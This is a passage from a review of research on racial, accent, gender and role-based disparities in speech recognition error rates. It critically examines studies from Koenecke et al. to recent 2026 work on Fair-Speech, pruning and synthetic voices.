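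The researchers cut out passages of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They then matched passages from the two collections on length and on the speaker's age and gender. This left 2,141 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 2,141 from 42 white speakers, 19.8 hours in all. Every system made nearly twice as many errors on the Black speakers' snippets:

| Average WER | Black speakers | White speakers |
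|---|---|---|
| All five systems | 35% | 19% |
| Microsoft (lowest error rates) | 27% | 15% |
| Apple (highest error rates) | 45% | 23% |
| Men, all five systems | 41% | 21% |
| Women, all five systems | 30% | 17% |

Average WER doesn't show how often a transcript failed altogether. Koenecke and colleagues suggest treating a snippet as unusable if its WER is above 50%. By that standard, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets were unusable, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. The Black speakers' average WER was 1.8 times the white speakers', but their share of unusable snippets was about 14 times as high.

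Koenecke and colleagues submitted their paper in October 2019, so its figures describe systems that are more than seven years old. Jurafsky and Martin report a more recent error rate of 16.2% for such interviews, less than half the 2020 average for Black speakers, although the systems and the scoring differ.

### The search for a cause

Recognisers of that period usually had two main parts. An acoustic model identified the speech sounds in the recording, and a language model estimated which word sequences were likely. Koenecke and colleagues looked for the source of the racial gap in both.

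The researchers first tested whether the systems lacked words that Black speakers used. Since the companies don't publish their systems' word lists, the researchers collected every word that each system had transcribed for any speaker. The list for Google's system covered 98.7% of the words that Black speakers said and 98.6% of the words that white speakers said, so missing vocabulary could not explain the gap.

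To examine grammar, "Racial disparities in automated speech recognition" used public language models as stand-ins for the speech recognition companies' own. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of reasonable next words at each point, so a lower figure means more predictable speech. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' snippets and 55 for the white speakers'. Some African American grammar had higher perplexity, such as "he a pastor" at 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor". But the Black speakers in the sample used fewer different words, which probably made their speech easier to predict overall.

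That left the sound. The researchers found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said. The error rates on these identical phrases were:

| System | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

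Koenecke and colleagues describe the racial gap on these phrases as equally large. That is true of the ratio of error rates, which averaged about 2.0, but the gap in percentage points shrank from 16 to about 10 because both groups' error rates were much lower on these short runs of common words. Either way, a large difference remained when the words were the same. The researchers conclude that the acoustic models performed poorly on the pronunciation and rhythm of African American English, probably because the companies had trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers. The explanation about training data is an inference, because the researchers had no access to that data.

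The study's main limit is that even the identical phrases came from different collections. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East, so some of the gap could be regional. Recording conditions also differed. The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape in 2004, while the others were recorded digitally from 2014 to 2017, and a phrase on an old tape can be harder to recognise whoever says it.

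Koenecke and colleagues answer the regional objection with two observations. Sacramento and Humboldt had similar median error rates (18% and 15%), although one is a state capital and the other is rural. And error rates rose with dialect density, the number of African American English features per word, which a linguist counted in 150 snippets:

| Site | Recorded | Dialect density | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
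| Princeville | 2004, tape | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 2016, digital | 0.088 | 31% |
| Rochester | 2016, digital | 0.047 | 20% |

Princeville has both the densest dialect and the oldest recordings, so its error rate could reflect either or both. Linguists recorded speakers in Washington and Rochester in the same year on digital equipment, so comparing those two cities better isolates the effect of dialect. The error rate was higher in the city with the denser dialect, and Rochester's Black speakers had almost the same error rate as Sacramento's white speakers. This is good evidence that dialect matters, but with only 13 speakers from Rochester and 39 from Washington, it only weakly supports any estimate of how much of the 16-point gap dialect explains.

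The diagnosis also reflects the systems in use at the time. Many newer systems, including Whisper, use one network to turn sound into text, so researchers can no longer cleanly attribute a fault to an acoustic model or a language model.

### Speakers from one region

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, removed the regional difference. All 16 of their speakers were long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, and their recordings came from a single collection. There were four African American speakers, four Caucasian American, four ChicanX (Mexican American) and four Yakama, who belong to a Native American people in Washington State. Each group had two men and two women. The paper appeared in 2025, but the researchers ran the tests in 2022:

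| System | African American | Caucasian American | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

IBM's system had the same word error rate for African American and Caucasian American speakers, so an audit of only those two groups would have found parity. Its error rate for ChicanX speakers was 14 points higher. Scott and colleagues write that the gaps were consistent across systems, but their figures only partly support this. The error rate was highest for ChicanX speakers on Amazon's and IBM's systems and for African American speakers on Google's, while Apple's system did equally badly for three groups.

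Speakers in this audit read single words aloud in the frame "write ... today", which is far from natural speech. The collection also contains interviews, but these did not yet have the detailed phonetic labels the researchers needed. The researchers expect word lists to understate the errors in conversation, where accent features are more frequent. With four people in a group, one unusual voice can move the group's average by several points.

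Scott and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gaps by checking whether errors fell on words in which the speaker used an accent feature, such as pronouncing "cot" and "caught" differently or "pin" and "pen" alike. Such features coincided with errors more often for African American speakers. With Google's system, the "caught" vowel coincided with five errors for African American speakers and one for Caucasian American speakers.

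Google's system made 2,075 errors on the African American speakers' recordings and 1,340 on the Caucasian American speakers'. The three features for which the paper gives counts coincided with 11 of the 2,075 errors and 7 of the 1,340. These counts are too small to support the paper's conclusion that such features cause the gap. Something else must account for nearly all of the 735 extra errors, perhaps other features of pronunciation or the voices of these particular speakers.

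### Sixteen systems over four years

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the gaps between demographic groups close without special effort as error rates fall. They tested 16 models released between October 2021 and November 2025 from Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Alibaba, Nvidia and Google.

The researchers ran each model on eight sets of English recordings with labelled accents. Most were of people reading aloud, including passages from *The Little Prince* and sentences from a hearing test. In each set, they compared a standard accent (mainstream US English or standard southern British English) with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and US English in the *Little Prince*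 readings.

The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In the British and Irish set, the correlation between release date and gap was −0.75, but the gap widened again with each of the last few releases, and the newest model's gap was back at the four-year average. The correlation was −0.60 in a set of non-native readers, where the model that did best on Vietnamese-accented speech still had a gap of 10 points.

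Newer models sometimes made many more errors than older ones, and the increases were larger for minority accents. The most extreme case was MMS, which Meta released in 2023 to cover more than 1,000 languages. On one list of hearing-test sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, its error rate was 65 points higher than that of the Whisper model released before it. Metzger and colleagues averaged the increase over every pair of models in which the later one did worse. On the same hearing-test sentences, the average increase was 14.4 points for Nkore speakers and 2.6 for US speakers. The average was larger for the minority accent in all eight sets, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

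They attribute this to how developers test new models. Of the 61 evaluations on English test sets that they counted in the developers' own reports, 12 used a set meant to cover several accents. The tests always included mainstream US English, so a developer would notice if a new model became worse at it but could easily miss a drop in accuracy on Nkore-accented English.

The evidence that gaps persist in these models is solid, but the evidence that they are not shrinking is weaker. With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about −0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate downward trend could go undetected. Ordering the models by release also mixes models with different aims, since MMS was not meant to replace Whisper for English. Choosing the worst accent in each set after seeing the results makes the gap larger, especially in a set with 22 accents. The only set of unscripted speech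 had no recording by a US speaker, so one of the researchers recorded a single sample, and the gap in that set depends on that person's voice.

On Fair-Speech, where speakers of every group respond to the same prompts, the gap in word error rate (WER) between Black and White speakers was much smaller in percentage points for the newer Qwen3-ASR-1.7B than for wav2vec2, although the ratio between the two groups' WERs was higher.

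### Accents on a public leaderboard

Part of the problem Metzger and colleagues describe is that widely used test sets contain few accents. The Open ASR Leaderboard, one of the best-known public rankings, has begun to change this. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, runs the leaderboard, which compares more than 60 systems on 11 datasets, according to *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Some of the paper's authors work for Nvidia, whose models appear in the ranking.

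In 2026 Hugging Face added recordings from two data companies, Appen and DataOceanAI, to its Open ASR Leaderboard. They contain scripted and conversational speech in five accents, and Hugging Face keeps them private to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. On 6 November 2026 it added Egyptian and Nigerian English, which Bezzam (2026) announced with staff of the company Liva AI in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*. According to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, no model is best at everything, with some doing better on American English and others on diverse accents.

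A leaderboard like this is better for comparing systems than groups. Every model transcribes the same Nigerian recordings, so differences in their error rates come from the models. But a gap between one model's error rates on Nigerian and Australian English also reflects differences in speakers, texts and microphones. The sets are also small, with the scripted Australian one lasting 1.42 hours and the Canadian one 1.53 hours. A developer choosing a recogniser for customers in Lagos needs the ranking on Nigerian English, which can be sound even if the measured gap between accents is not.

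### Home-care visits

Recordings of linguists' interviews and of people reading sentences aloud are cleaner than most speech that companies and hospitals want to transcribe. For *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) recorded nurses' visits to patients of VNS Health, a home-care provider in New York City, with a wireless microphone on both nurse and patient. They eventually wanted to use what patients say to detect those at risk.

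The researchers recruited 16 Black and 19 White patients, but the error rates come from only ten of them, five Black and five White. They chose the ten longest recordings in which the patient talked a lot and there was little background noise, and transcribed 860 patient utterances by hand. They didn't use commercial transcription services, because these had an error rate of 14% against the team's own transcripts. The median error rates of the machines were far higher:

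| System | Black patients | White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general version | 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| Amazon, medical version | 54% | 37% | 17 points |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 75% | 72% | 3 points |

Whisper had the smallest gap in WER between Black and White patients, but it would have been the worst choice for either group. The differences for the two Amazon systems were statistically significant, but the test compared utterances rather than patients. It can show that a system did worse on these five Black patients than on these five White patients, but ten people are too few to show that the same holds for other patients.

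Some errors came from the software crediting a patient's words to the nurse, which often happened when the two talked quickly or over each other. Words credited to the wrong person are effectively lost to the nurse or the risk model. Error rates were highest for short utterances, and with Amazon's general version the average WER was 86% for utterances under five words and 37% for those over eleven. Utterance length probably doesn't explain the racial gap, since both groups averaged nearly 13 words per utterance. But the gap may partly reflect differences in how well the software separated the speakers, which a test of the recogniser alone would not measure.

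Zolnoori and colleagues also checked how the errors affected content by comparing LIWC scores for the machine and human transcripts. LIWC is a program that counts words in psychological categories such as emotion or social life. Both Amazon systems distorted the emotion category most for Black patients. The general version distorted the social category and the category for motives such as risk and reward slightly more for White patients. So the group with more word errors did not have more distorted scores in every category.

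### Psychiatric interviews in India

The speaker's role in a conversation can also affect the error rate. Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, tested eight models on 162 interviews at an Indian psychiatric hospital. The interviews were in Kannada, Hindi and Indian English, and the researchers recorded them on ordinary phones, often in busy wards. They found large differences between models and languages:

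| System | Indian English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 14.2% | 18.5% | 35.0% |
| Saarika 2.5 (Sarvam, an Indian company) | 34.3% | 39.0% | 54.4% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 98.6% |
| Google Speech-to-Text | 74.6% | 85.6% | 94.9% |

To compare speakers, Kumar and colleagues needed word timings to assign each word to the doctor or the patient. Gemini did not provide these, so they used Sarvam's model. Its median error rate was 56.8% for patients and 50.5% for doctors, a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that patients speak more hesitantly, give short answers, mix languages and use local words, while doctors use predictable phrasing. Patients may also have been further from the phone.

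Splitting the speakers by gender as well changes the picture:

| Median WER, all languages | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 48.4% | 62.6% |
| Men | 65.6% | 63.2% |

Overall, doctors had lower error rates than patients only among women. But the study had only seven clinicians, and none of the men conducted an interview in English, the language with the lowest error rates, so part of the male doctors' poor result comes from a difference between languages. Male doctors had a lower error rate than male patients in Hindi (56.7% against 62.4%) but a higher one in Kannada (76.3% against 71.9%). The paper's text describes male patients as the worst-served group, although male doctors have the highest error rate in its figures.

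The figures for gender alone are harder to use. In Hindi, the median error rate is 46.5% for men as a whole, but 56.7% for male doctors and 62.4% for male patients. A group's median can't be lower than the medians of both its parts, so the researchers must have scored the two breakdowns differently, and only comparisons within one breakdown are reliable.

Differences in language can inflate the gap between education groups. Over all three languages, the error rate was 37.6% for patients with a degree and 43.2% for those without one, partly because more of the graduates spoke English to the doctor. Graduates supplied about two thirds of the English interviews, but only about a quarter of the Hindi and a fifth of the Kannada ones. Within English, their error rate was slightly higher than that of non-graduates (32.8% against 31.9%). Within Hindi and Kannada, it was lower by 2.3 and 5.4 points.

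Some subgroups are so small that their error rates reflect individual speakers. The highest error rate by region was 60.8%, for patients from western India who spoke English. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people from this region often use abbreviations, but the 60.8% rate comes from one recording.

### Amazon's audit of its own assistant

Companies hold far more everyday speech than any outside researcher can collect. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022), Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, all Amazon employees, studied the recogniser behind the company's voice assistant, Alexa. They had 4.5 million hours of recordings from users but did not know the users' race or ethnicity, so they used each device's approximate location to look up census data for its ZIP code (the US postal area). For each census category, they grouped the ZIP codes in which at least 75% of residents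 belonged to it.

They then picked the category for which the recogniser was least confident in its output, and called its 431 ZIP codes the bottom cohort. They do not say which category it was. On a smaller set with human transcripts, the word error rate for this cohort was 41.7% higher than for everyone else. The paper reports only relative differences, so a reader can't tell whether Alexa misheard one word in fifty for these users or one in five.

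Their other method used no demographic data. A program grouped users into 50 clusters by the sound of their voices, and the researchers took the 10% of clusters with the lowest confidence. The error rate in those clusters was 65% higher than in the rest. The gap was larger than the one found using ZIP codes, and the group of badly served users was much larger, at 10% of the total against 0.8%. But some clusters will always have the lowest confidence, so the result doesn't show that any social group is worse off. The researchers had not analysed who was in the low-confidence clusters.

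ZIP codes also group speakers imprecisely. The team trained a classifier to recognise the bottom cohort by sound, and it assigned only 40% of the recordings from that cohort's ZIP codes to the cohort. If only the speakers in those recordings had a higher error rate and the rest did as well as everyone else, the 41.7% difference for the whole cohort would mean a difference of about 104% for those speakers.

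The team removed the 3.9% of utterances with the lowest confidence because it judged them to be mostly noise. This may also have narrowed the measured gap, if some of those utterances were real speech that the recogniser could not handle and more of them came from the bottom cohort.

Three people independently transcribed each utterance, and all three disagreed on 26.2% of the bottom cohort's utterances and 16.9% of the others. The researchers suggest that the transcribers, like the model, may have had less exposure to the bottom cohort's kind of speech. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in the reference transcripts.

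The Amazon team could retrain the model, so it also tried to narrow the gap. In the newer type of model it started from, the bottom cohort's error rate was 56.3% higher than everyone else's. Adding each speaker's cohort as an input cut the difference to 38.5%, as the bottom cohort's error rate fell by 10% and everyone else's rose by 1.6%. Adding more of the bottom cohort's recordings to the training data instead cut the difference to 46.2%.

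Amazon audited its own product, so it chose what to publish, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Other developers publish more. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* reports that the company's model for children's speech had an error rate of 31% at ages 3 to 4, 11% at 5 to 7, 10% at 8 to 11 and 5% at 12 and over. DrivenData also released the model, so others can test it on their own recordings. But it chose the test set and the rival models, and a developer's model usually does better on recordings like those it was trained on than on speech from a new classroom.

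### Cause and cost

People who run a speech recognition service first need to know how large the error gap between groups is for their own users, on their current system and devices. An audit of the service's own traffic can measure this. The remedy depends on the cause of the gap. More training data from a group will help little if, for example, the gap arises because the software confuses the patient's speech with the nurse's.

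Audits of natural speech can rule out some causes of differences in error rates but rarely isolate one. Dheram and colleagues checked that the two cohorts made similar kinds of requests with similar background noise. This rules out two explanations but leaves others, such as accent, age and distance from the device. Koenecke and colleagues could compare identical wording only for short phrases that speakers in both groups happened to say.

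Error rates do not measure how much the errors affect users, which depends on which words are wrong. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, describe a test on 300 workplace recordings that contain exact values such as phone numbers and file paths. Whisper-large-v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.3% of the values and Parakeet 78.8%. Two groups of speakers could likewise have the same WER but differ in how many of their exact values are preserved.

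The home-care recordings contain a small example of the reverse. Both Amazon systems had a higher WER for Black patients but a higher error rate on names, such as those of medicines, people and places, for White patients. The ten visits contained only 73 such names, too few to generalise from. Still, a nurse who wanted the transcript mainly for the names of medicines would have ranked the systems' accuracy for the two groups differently from an auditor who compared WER.

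## Tests in which every group says the same thing

In recordings of natural speech, groups can differ both in how they talk and in what they say. A test can remove differences in what they say by using the same words for every speaker, as Koenecke and colleagues did on a small scale with their identical phrases. This tests conditional parity, with the text as the condition. Vocabulary, grammar and sentence length are the same for both groups, so any remaining gap must come from the voices, the recordings or the model. Scoring is also simpler because everyone says the same number of words, so pooling all the words gives the same error rate as averaging over speakers.

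The effects of voice and model on error rates are hard to separate, because an accent is difficult only for a recogniser that has learned too little about it. The effect of the recordings is easier to check. If a second recogniser transcribes both groups equally well from the same files, the recordings contain enough information for a better model to close the first recogniser's gap.

### The Fair-Speech corpus

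Several recent studies use the Fair-Speech dataset as a fixed-text test. Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record voice commands, and published about 26,500 recordings with an average length of 7.4 seconds. The speakers reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language. The largest of the seven ethnic groups, Black or African American, has 180 speakers, and the smallest, Middle Eastern or North African, has 17.

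These speakers answered broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song or make plans with friends, and "provided their own audio commands", according to the dataset paper, *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers avoided scripts because people who read aloud pause in unnatural places and may mispronounce names they don't know. Herron and colleagues correctly write that the speakers were not reading, but two other later papers call the recordings read speech. Ginjala and colleagues write that all the speakers read the same sentences, so any difference in error rates comes from the sound or the model. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) also call it read speech in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*.

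Fair-Speech sets the topic but lets speakers choose their own words. Recording lengths are consistent with this. Speakers aged 46 to 65 averaged 8.9 seconds per recording and those aged 18 to 22 averaged 6.5, based on totals published by Kolluri and colleagues, although slower speech may account for part of the difference. One speaker may ask for a song with a plain English title and another for an artist whose name was not in the recogniser's training data. The recogniser will probably make more errors on the second request, whatever the speakers' accents. Comparing groups on Fair-Speech is better controlled than comparing two sets of interviews, but differences in wording can still contribute to a gap in error rates.

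Veliche and colleagues published error rates for four recognisers. Two were Meta's own, one trained on 29,800 hours of transcribed video and the other on those hours plus about 2 million hours that larger models had transcribed:

| WER on Fair-Speech | Black speakers | White speakers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, human transcripts only | 14.2% | 6.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| Meta, with machine transcripts | 4.9% | 4.0% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
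| Whisper-small | 17.0% | 4.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| Whisper-large-v2 | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.9% | 3.9% |

The gap between Black and White speakers almost closed with the extra data, but Meta's second model is also nearly six times as large as its first, which may explain some of the improvement. The gap between men and women is partly due to the makeup of the sample, since many more of the Black speakers' recordings came from men than from women.

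Veliche and colleagues then fitted a regression to the errors of Meta's better model. It treats the number of errors in recording j by speaker i as a random count with mean λ, where N is the number of words, μ is an effect of the speaker's group and r is an effect of the individual speaker:

$$\log \lambda_{ij} = \log N_{ij} + \mu_{f(i)} + r_i$$

The model's raw error rate for White speakers was 0.82 times its rate for Black speakers. In the regression, the ratio was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.57). Native and non-native English speakers had almost equal raw rates (4.66% and 4.71%), but in the regression the model made 18% fewer errors on non-native speakers. The raw and regression results probably differ because a few speakers with very high error rates strongly affect a pooled rate, while the regression compares typical speakers. By the raw rates, the model is close to WER parity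 between Black and White speakers, but it makes about twice as many errors for a typical Black speaker as for a typical White speaker.

The reference transcripts were made carefully, but a linguist who checked 200 of them found an error rate of 1.47%. That was minor when recognisers had error rates above 10%, but it matters more now that the best ones have rates of about 3% for some groups.

### Recognisers with a language model inside

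Ginjala and colleagues used Fair-Speech to test a worry that the newest recognisers might replace a dialect speaker's words with more standard ones when the sound is unclear. The worry concerns the decoder, the part of a recogniser that produces the text. In wav2vec2, the decoder maps sounds to letters with no knowledge of language. Whisper's decoder learned which words tend to follow each other from the transcripts in its training data. The newest recognisers use a large language model that has already learned from huge amounts of written text, most of it in standard English.

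The table gives their results for the nine models. The last column is calculated from the error rates they publish:

| Model | Language model in the decoder | Overall WER | Worst-to-best ratio, seven ethnic groups | Black-to-White ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 | none | 32.2% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | learned from transcripts | 11.5% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Whisper-medium | learned from transcripts | 8.8% | 3.3 | 1.3 |
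| Whisper-large-v3 | learned from transcripts | 7.8% | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | large language model | 5.9% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | large language model | 4.7% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | large language model | 6.6% | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | large language model | 9.0% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | large language model | 8.0% | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate with every model. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that large language models do not amplify racial bias, because the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's is no higher for the newest recognisers than for Whisper. But the ratio of Black to White speakers' error rates is at least 3.0 for the Qwen models and at most 1.8 for Whisper, which suggests the opposite.

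Whisper's low Black-to-White ratios may not be real, however. Using Whisper-small on the same corpus, Ginjala and colleagues measured a WER of 10.5% for White speakers, and Veliche and colleagues measured 4.5%. Their figures for Black speakers were much closer (18.6% and 17.0%). Veliche and colleagues' figures give Whisper-small a ratio of 3.8, as high as that of any Qwen model.

Long recordings could explain part of the discrepancy. Whisper processes 30 seconds of sound at a time, and software that stops after the first 30 seconds loses the rest. Kolluri and colleagues removed 54 recordings that were shorter than half a second or longer than 30 seconds. Of these, 27 came from White speakers and 34 from people aged 46 to 65. People in that age range had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper-large-v3 in Ginjala and colleagues' tests, but the lowest with Whisper-small in Veliche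 and colleagues' tests. The Whisper tests are a poor baseline for judging the newer decoders until someone reruns them with the long recordings handled properly.

Even with a valid baseline, the models differ in their training data and in how they process audio, so the comparison can't isolate the decoder's effect. Comparing the two Granite models comes closest, because they share the part that processes audio and differ in the size of the language model. The larger one had a lower error rate for Black speakers (12.1% against 13.4%) and a lower worst-to-best ratio.

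### Damaged recordings

Ginjala and colleagues also damaged the recordings by adding noise, echo or silence, or by blanking out parts of the sound, each at three strengths. Here the words really do stay the same, because each damaged file is a copy of a clean one.

Severe damage to the audio brought the groups' error rates proportionally closer. With 30% of the sound blanked out, the ratio of the worst ethnic group's WER to the best group's fell for every model, to between 0.36 and 0.79 of its value on clean audio. At the same time, overall WER rose from 4.7% to 33.9% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and from 11.5% to 57.8% for Whisper-small. The paper calls this pattern "low-accuracy parity". Noise as loud as the speech also lowered the ratio for most models, but Granite-Speech-8B's rose by 12%.

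The effect on accents in Common Voice was sometimes the reverse:

| Model and damage | Worst-to-best ratio, clean | Worst-to-best ratio, damaged | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, noise 10 decibels below the speech | 1.8 | 3.0 | African accent 8.0% → 11.5%, Canadian 4.6% → 3.9% |
| Whisper-small, silence added equal to 25% of the length | 3.2 | 15.0 | African accent's WER roughly quadrupled |
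| Whisper-large-v3, silence added equal to 75% of the length | 5.4 | 7.5 | English accent 7.7% → 30.4%, Indian 19.2% → 14.5% |

The ratio of 15.0 depends on 51 recordings with African accents, so its exact size is unreliable. In the last row, the added silence stopped some of the runaway insertions that Whisper-large-v3 produces on Indian-accented speech but set off new ones on speech from England. Ginjala and colleagues found that Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the fairest model across accents on clean recordings, but its ratio rose by 63% in moderate noise. A company whose customers call from the street should therefore compare groups on street recordings.

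### Removing layers from a recogniser

Developers often shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, and usually check only that the overall error rate hasn't risen much. Kolluri and colleagues examined how shrinking affects each group's error rate. Their recogniser feeds the output of Whisper's encoder, the stack of layers that processes sound, into the language model Qwen2.5-3B through a small connecting network. They removed the top layers of the encoder two at a time, retrained the connecting network after each cut, and tested each version on Fair-Speech.

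With the small version of Whisper, which has 12 encoder layers, the results for Black and Asian speakers were:

| Layers removed | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.3% | 17.9% | 18.4 points | 2.03 |
| 2 | 49.1% | 28.9% | 20.2 points | 1.70 |
| 4 | 69.3% | 45.8% | 23.5 points | 1.51 |
| 6 | 77.1% | 51.9% | 25.2 points | 1.49 |
| 8 | 103.6% | 91.9% | 11.7 points | 1.13 |

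The ratio of error rates showed the system becoming fairer with every cut. The gap showed it becoming less fair until six layers were gone, but fairer than the intact system once eight were gone. By then its output was useless for every group. The groups' error rates converged because the system got almost every word wrong, and Asian speakers lost more correct words because they had started with more.

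The large version has 32 layers and lost accuracy more slowly. Removing two layers lowered the overall WER from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised it for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. Kolluri and colleagues present this as an example of the overall figure concealing harm to one group. Their evidence is weak, although such concealment could easily happen. They trained each version once, and retraining the connecting network from a different random start might shift the results by as much as a percentage point. Their significance test resamples recordings, although each speaker supplied about 45 of them. Resampling speakers would be better, but Fair-Speech has no speaker identifiers, according to *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (2026).

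The changes after deeper cuts are too large to be noise. With eight layers removed, the error rate was 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers. The gap had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points, but the ratio barely changed (1.99 to 1.92) because both groups' error rates had roughly doubled. On Common Voice, the ratio between Indian and US accents varied between 1.26 and 1.48 as more layers were removed, and ended about where it began (1.39 against 1.42).

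Kolluri and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. They report that this helped the best-served groups most, which is true after heavy pruning. With ten layers removed, fine-tuning cut the error rate by 8.0 points for Asian speakers and 3.3 for Black speakers. On the intact system, the gains were about equal, at 2.6 and 2.8 points.

These figures all come from a weak recogniser. Whisper-large-v2 on its own had an error rate of 9.5% for Black speakers in Veliche and colleagues' tests, about a third of the 27.2% here. Kolluri and colleagues trained the connecting network on only 100 hours of people reading sentences aloud. A commercial system might respond differently to pruning.

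### Synthetic and converted voices

Unlike the recordings in Fair-Speech, synthetic speech can repeat exactly the same sentence in any voice. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* uses a test set of 120 sentences in 24 synthetic voices, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and four accents. Each voice reads every sentence in ten speaking styles, such as cheerful or whispered. That makes 28,800 clips, which would be very hard to collect from real people. The paper uses them mainly to examine how models represent speech internally, rather than to compare transcripts.

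Voice conversion starts from a real recording and changes the voice. The ideal that such a test checks is counterfactual fairness. Lin and colleagues describe one version of it, in which a recogniser should be as likely to produce the correct transcript from the converted recording as from the original:

$$P(\hat{Y} = y \mid X = x) = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid X = x')$$

Here x is a recording of the text y, and x′ is the same utterance in the voice of another group. Lin and colleagues warn that current voice conversion methods inevitably alter other properties of the sound, so a difference in errors may come from the conversion itself. Ordinary conversion changes a voice's timbre but leaves much of the accent in place, which limits its use for testing accents.

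Synthetic speech can also cause errors that real speech would not. *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?* (Lau, Tan and colleagues, 2023) tested five recognisers on sentences that had both synthetic and human recordings. Depending on the recogniser, between 13% and 34% of the failures on synthetic speech were false alarms, where the recogniser correctly transcribed a person reading the same sentence. Those recognisers and synthesisers are now old.

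*Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with recent systems, running six recognisers on 507 Turkish recordings and on synthetic copies of them. Copies in a synthesiser's built-in voices estimated the true error rate only about as well as 9 randomly chosen real recordings would, because the error rate on them was 5.7 points lower than on the real speech. Matching the pitch of the built-in voice to the real speaker's made the copies even easier to transcribe, so a test that imitates men and women by changing pitch alone is unlikely to be realistic. The best copies, which cloned each speaker's voice and added the background noise and sound quality of the original recording, did as well as 122 real recordings, with a confidence interval from 49 to 239.

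Cloned speech can reproduce which sentences are hard for a recogniser without reproducing how hard they are. The synthesiser VoxCPM2 best matched which sentences were hard, with a correlation of 0.62 between errors on real and cloned sentences, but the error rate on its clones was 10.2 points lower than on real speech. Tuncer and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, and accurate error rates matter most for such a comparison. Suppose that synthetic speech lowers the error rate by 6 points for one accent and 2 points for another. The measured gap between the accents is then off by 4 points, even if both groups say the same sentences. Such a difference is plausible, since accents that are scarce in recognisers' training data are probably scarce in synthesisers' training data too. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that simplified synthetic accents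 may miss the variety among real speakers.

Quality control can itself introduce bias. A recogniser transcribed the 28,800 clips, and the 3.1% whose transcripts differed from the text by more than 5% were regenerated. This removes clips that the synthesiser garbled, but also some clear clips that the recogniser transcribed badly, which a test of unequal errors needs. All the clips come from one synthesiser, and their ages and accents are those that listeners perceive, not those of real speakers.

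*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) gives some reassurance about using synthetic voices. It tested speech assistants and found similar patterns of bias with clones of three real speakers and with ordinary synthetic voices. But clones are synthetic too, so a stronger check is to record real people reading the sentences on which the synthetic voices differ most.

### What a script leaves out

When every group says the same words, a test can't measure any disparity caused by differences in wording. Herron and colleagues point out that if groups use different vocabulary and grammar in real life, a corpus in which they all say comparable things can't estimate real-world bias accurately. The measured gap can be larger or smaller than the real one. In Koenecke and colleagues' interviews, the Black speakers' wording was easier for a language model to predict than the white speakers', which may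 have helped the recognisers transcribe the Black speakers.

Grammar can also raise the error rate. Speakers of African American English sometimes leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". If the recogniser prints "she is happy", a scorer counts one insertion against two spoken words, which is a WER of 50%. If the speaker reads "she is happy" from a script, the same output has no errors.

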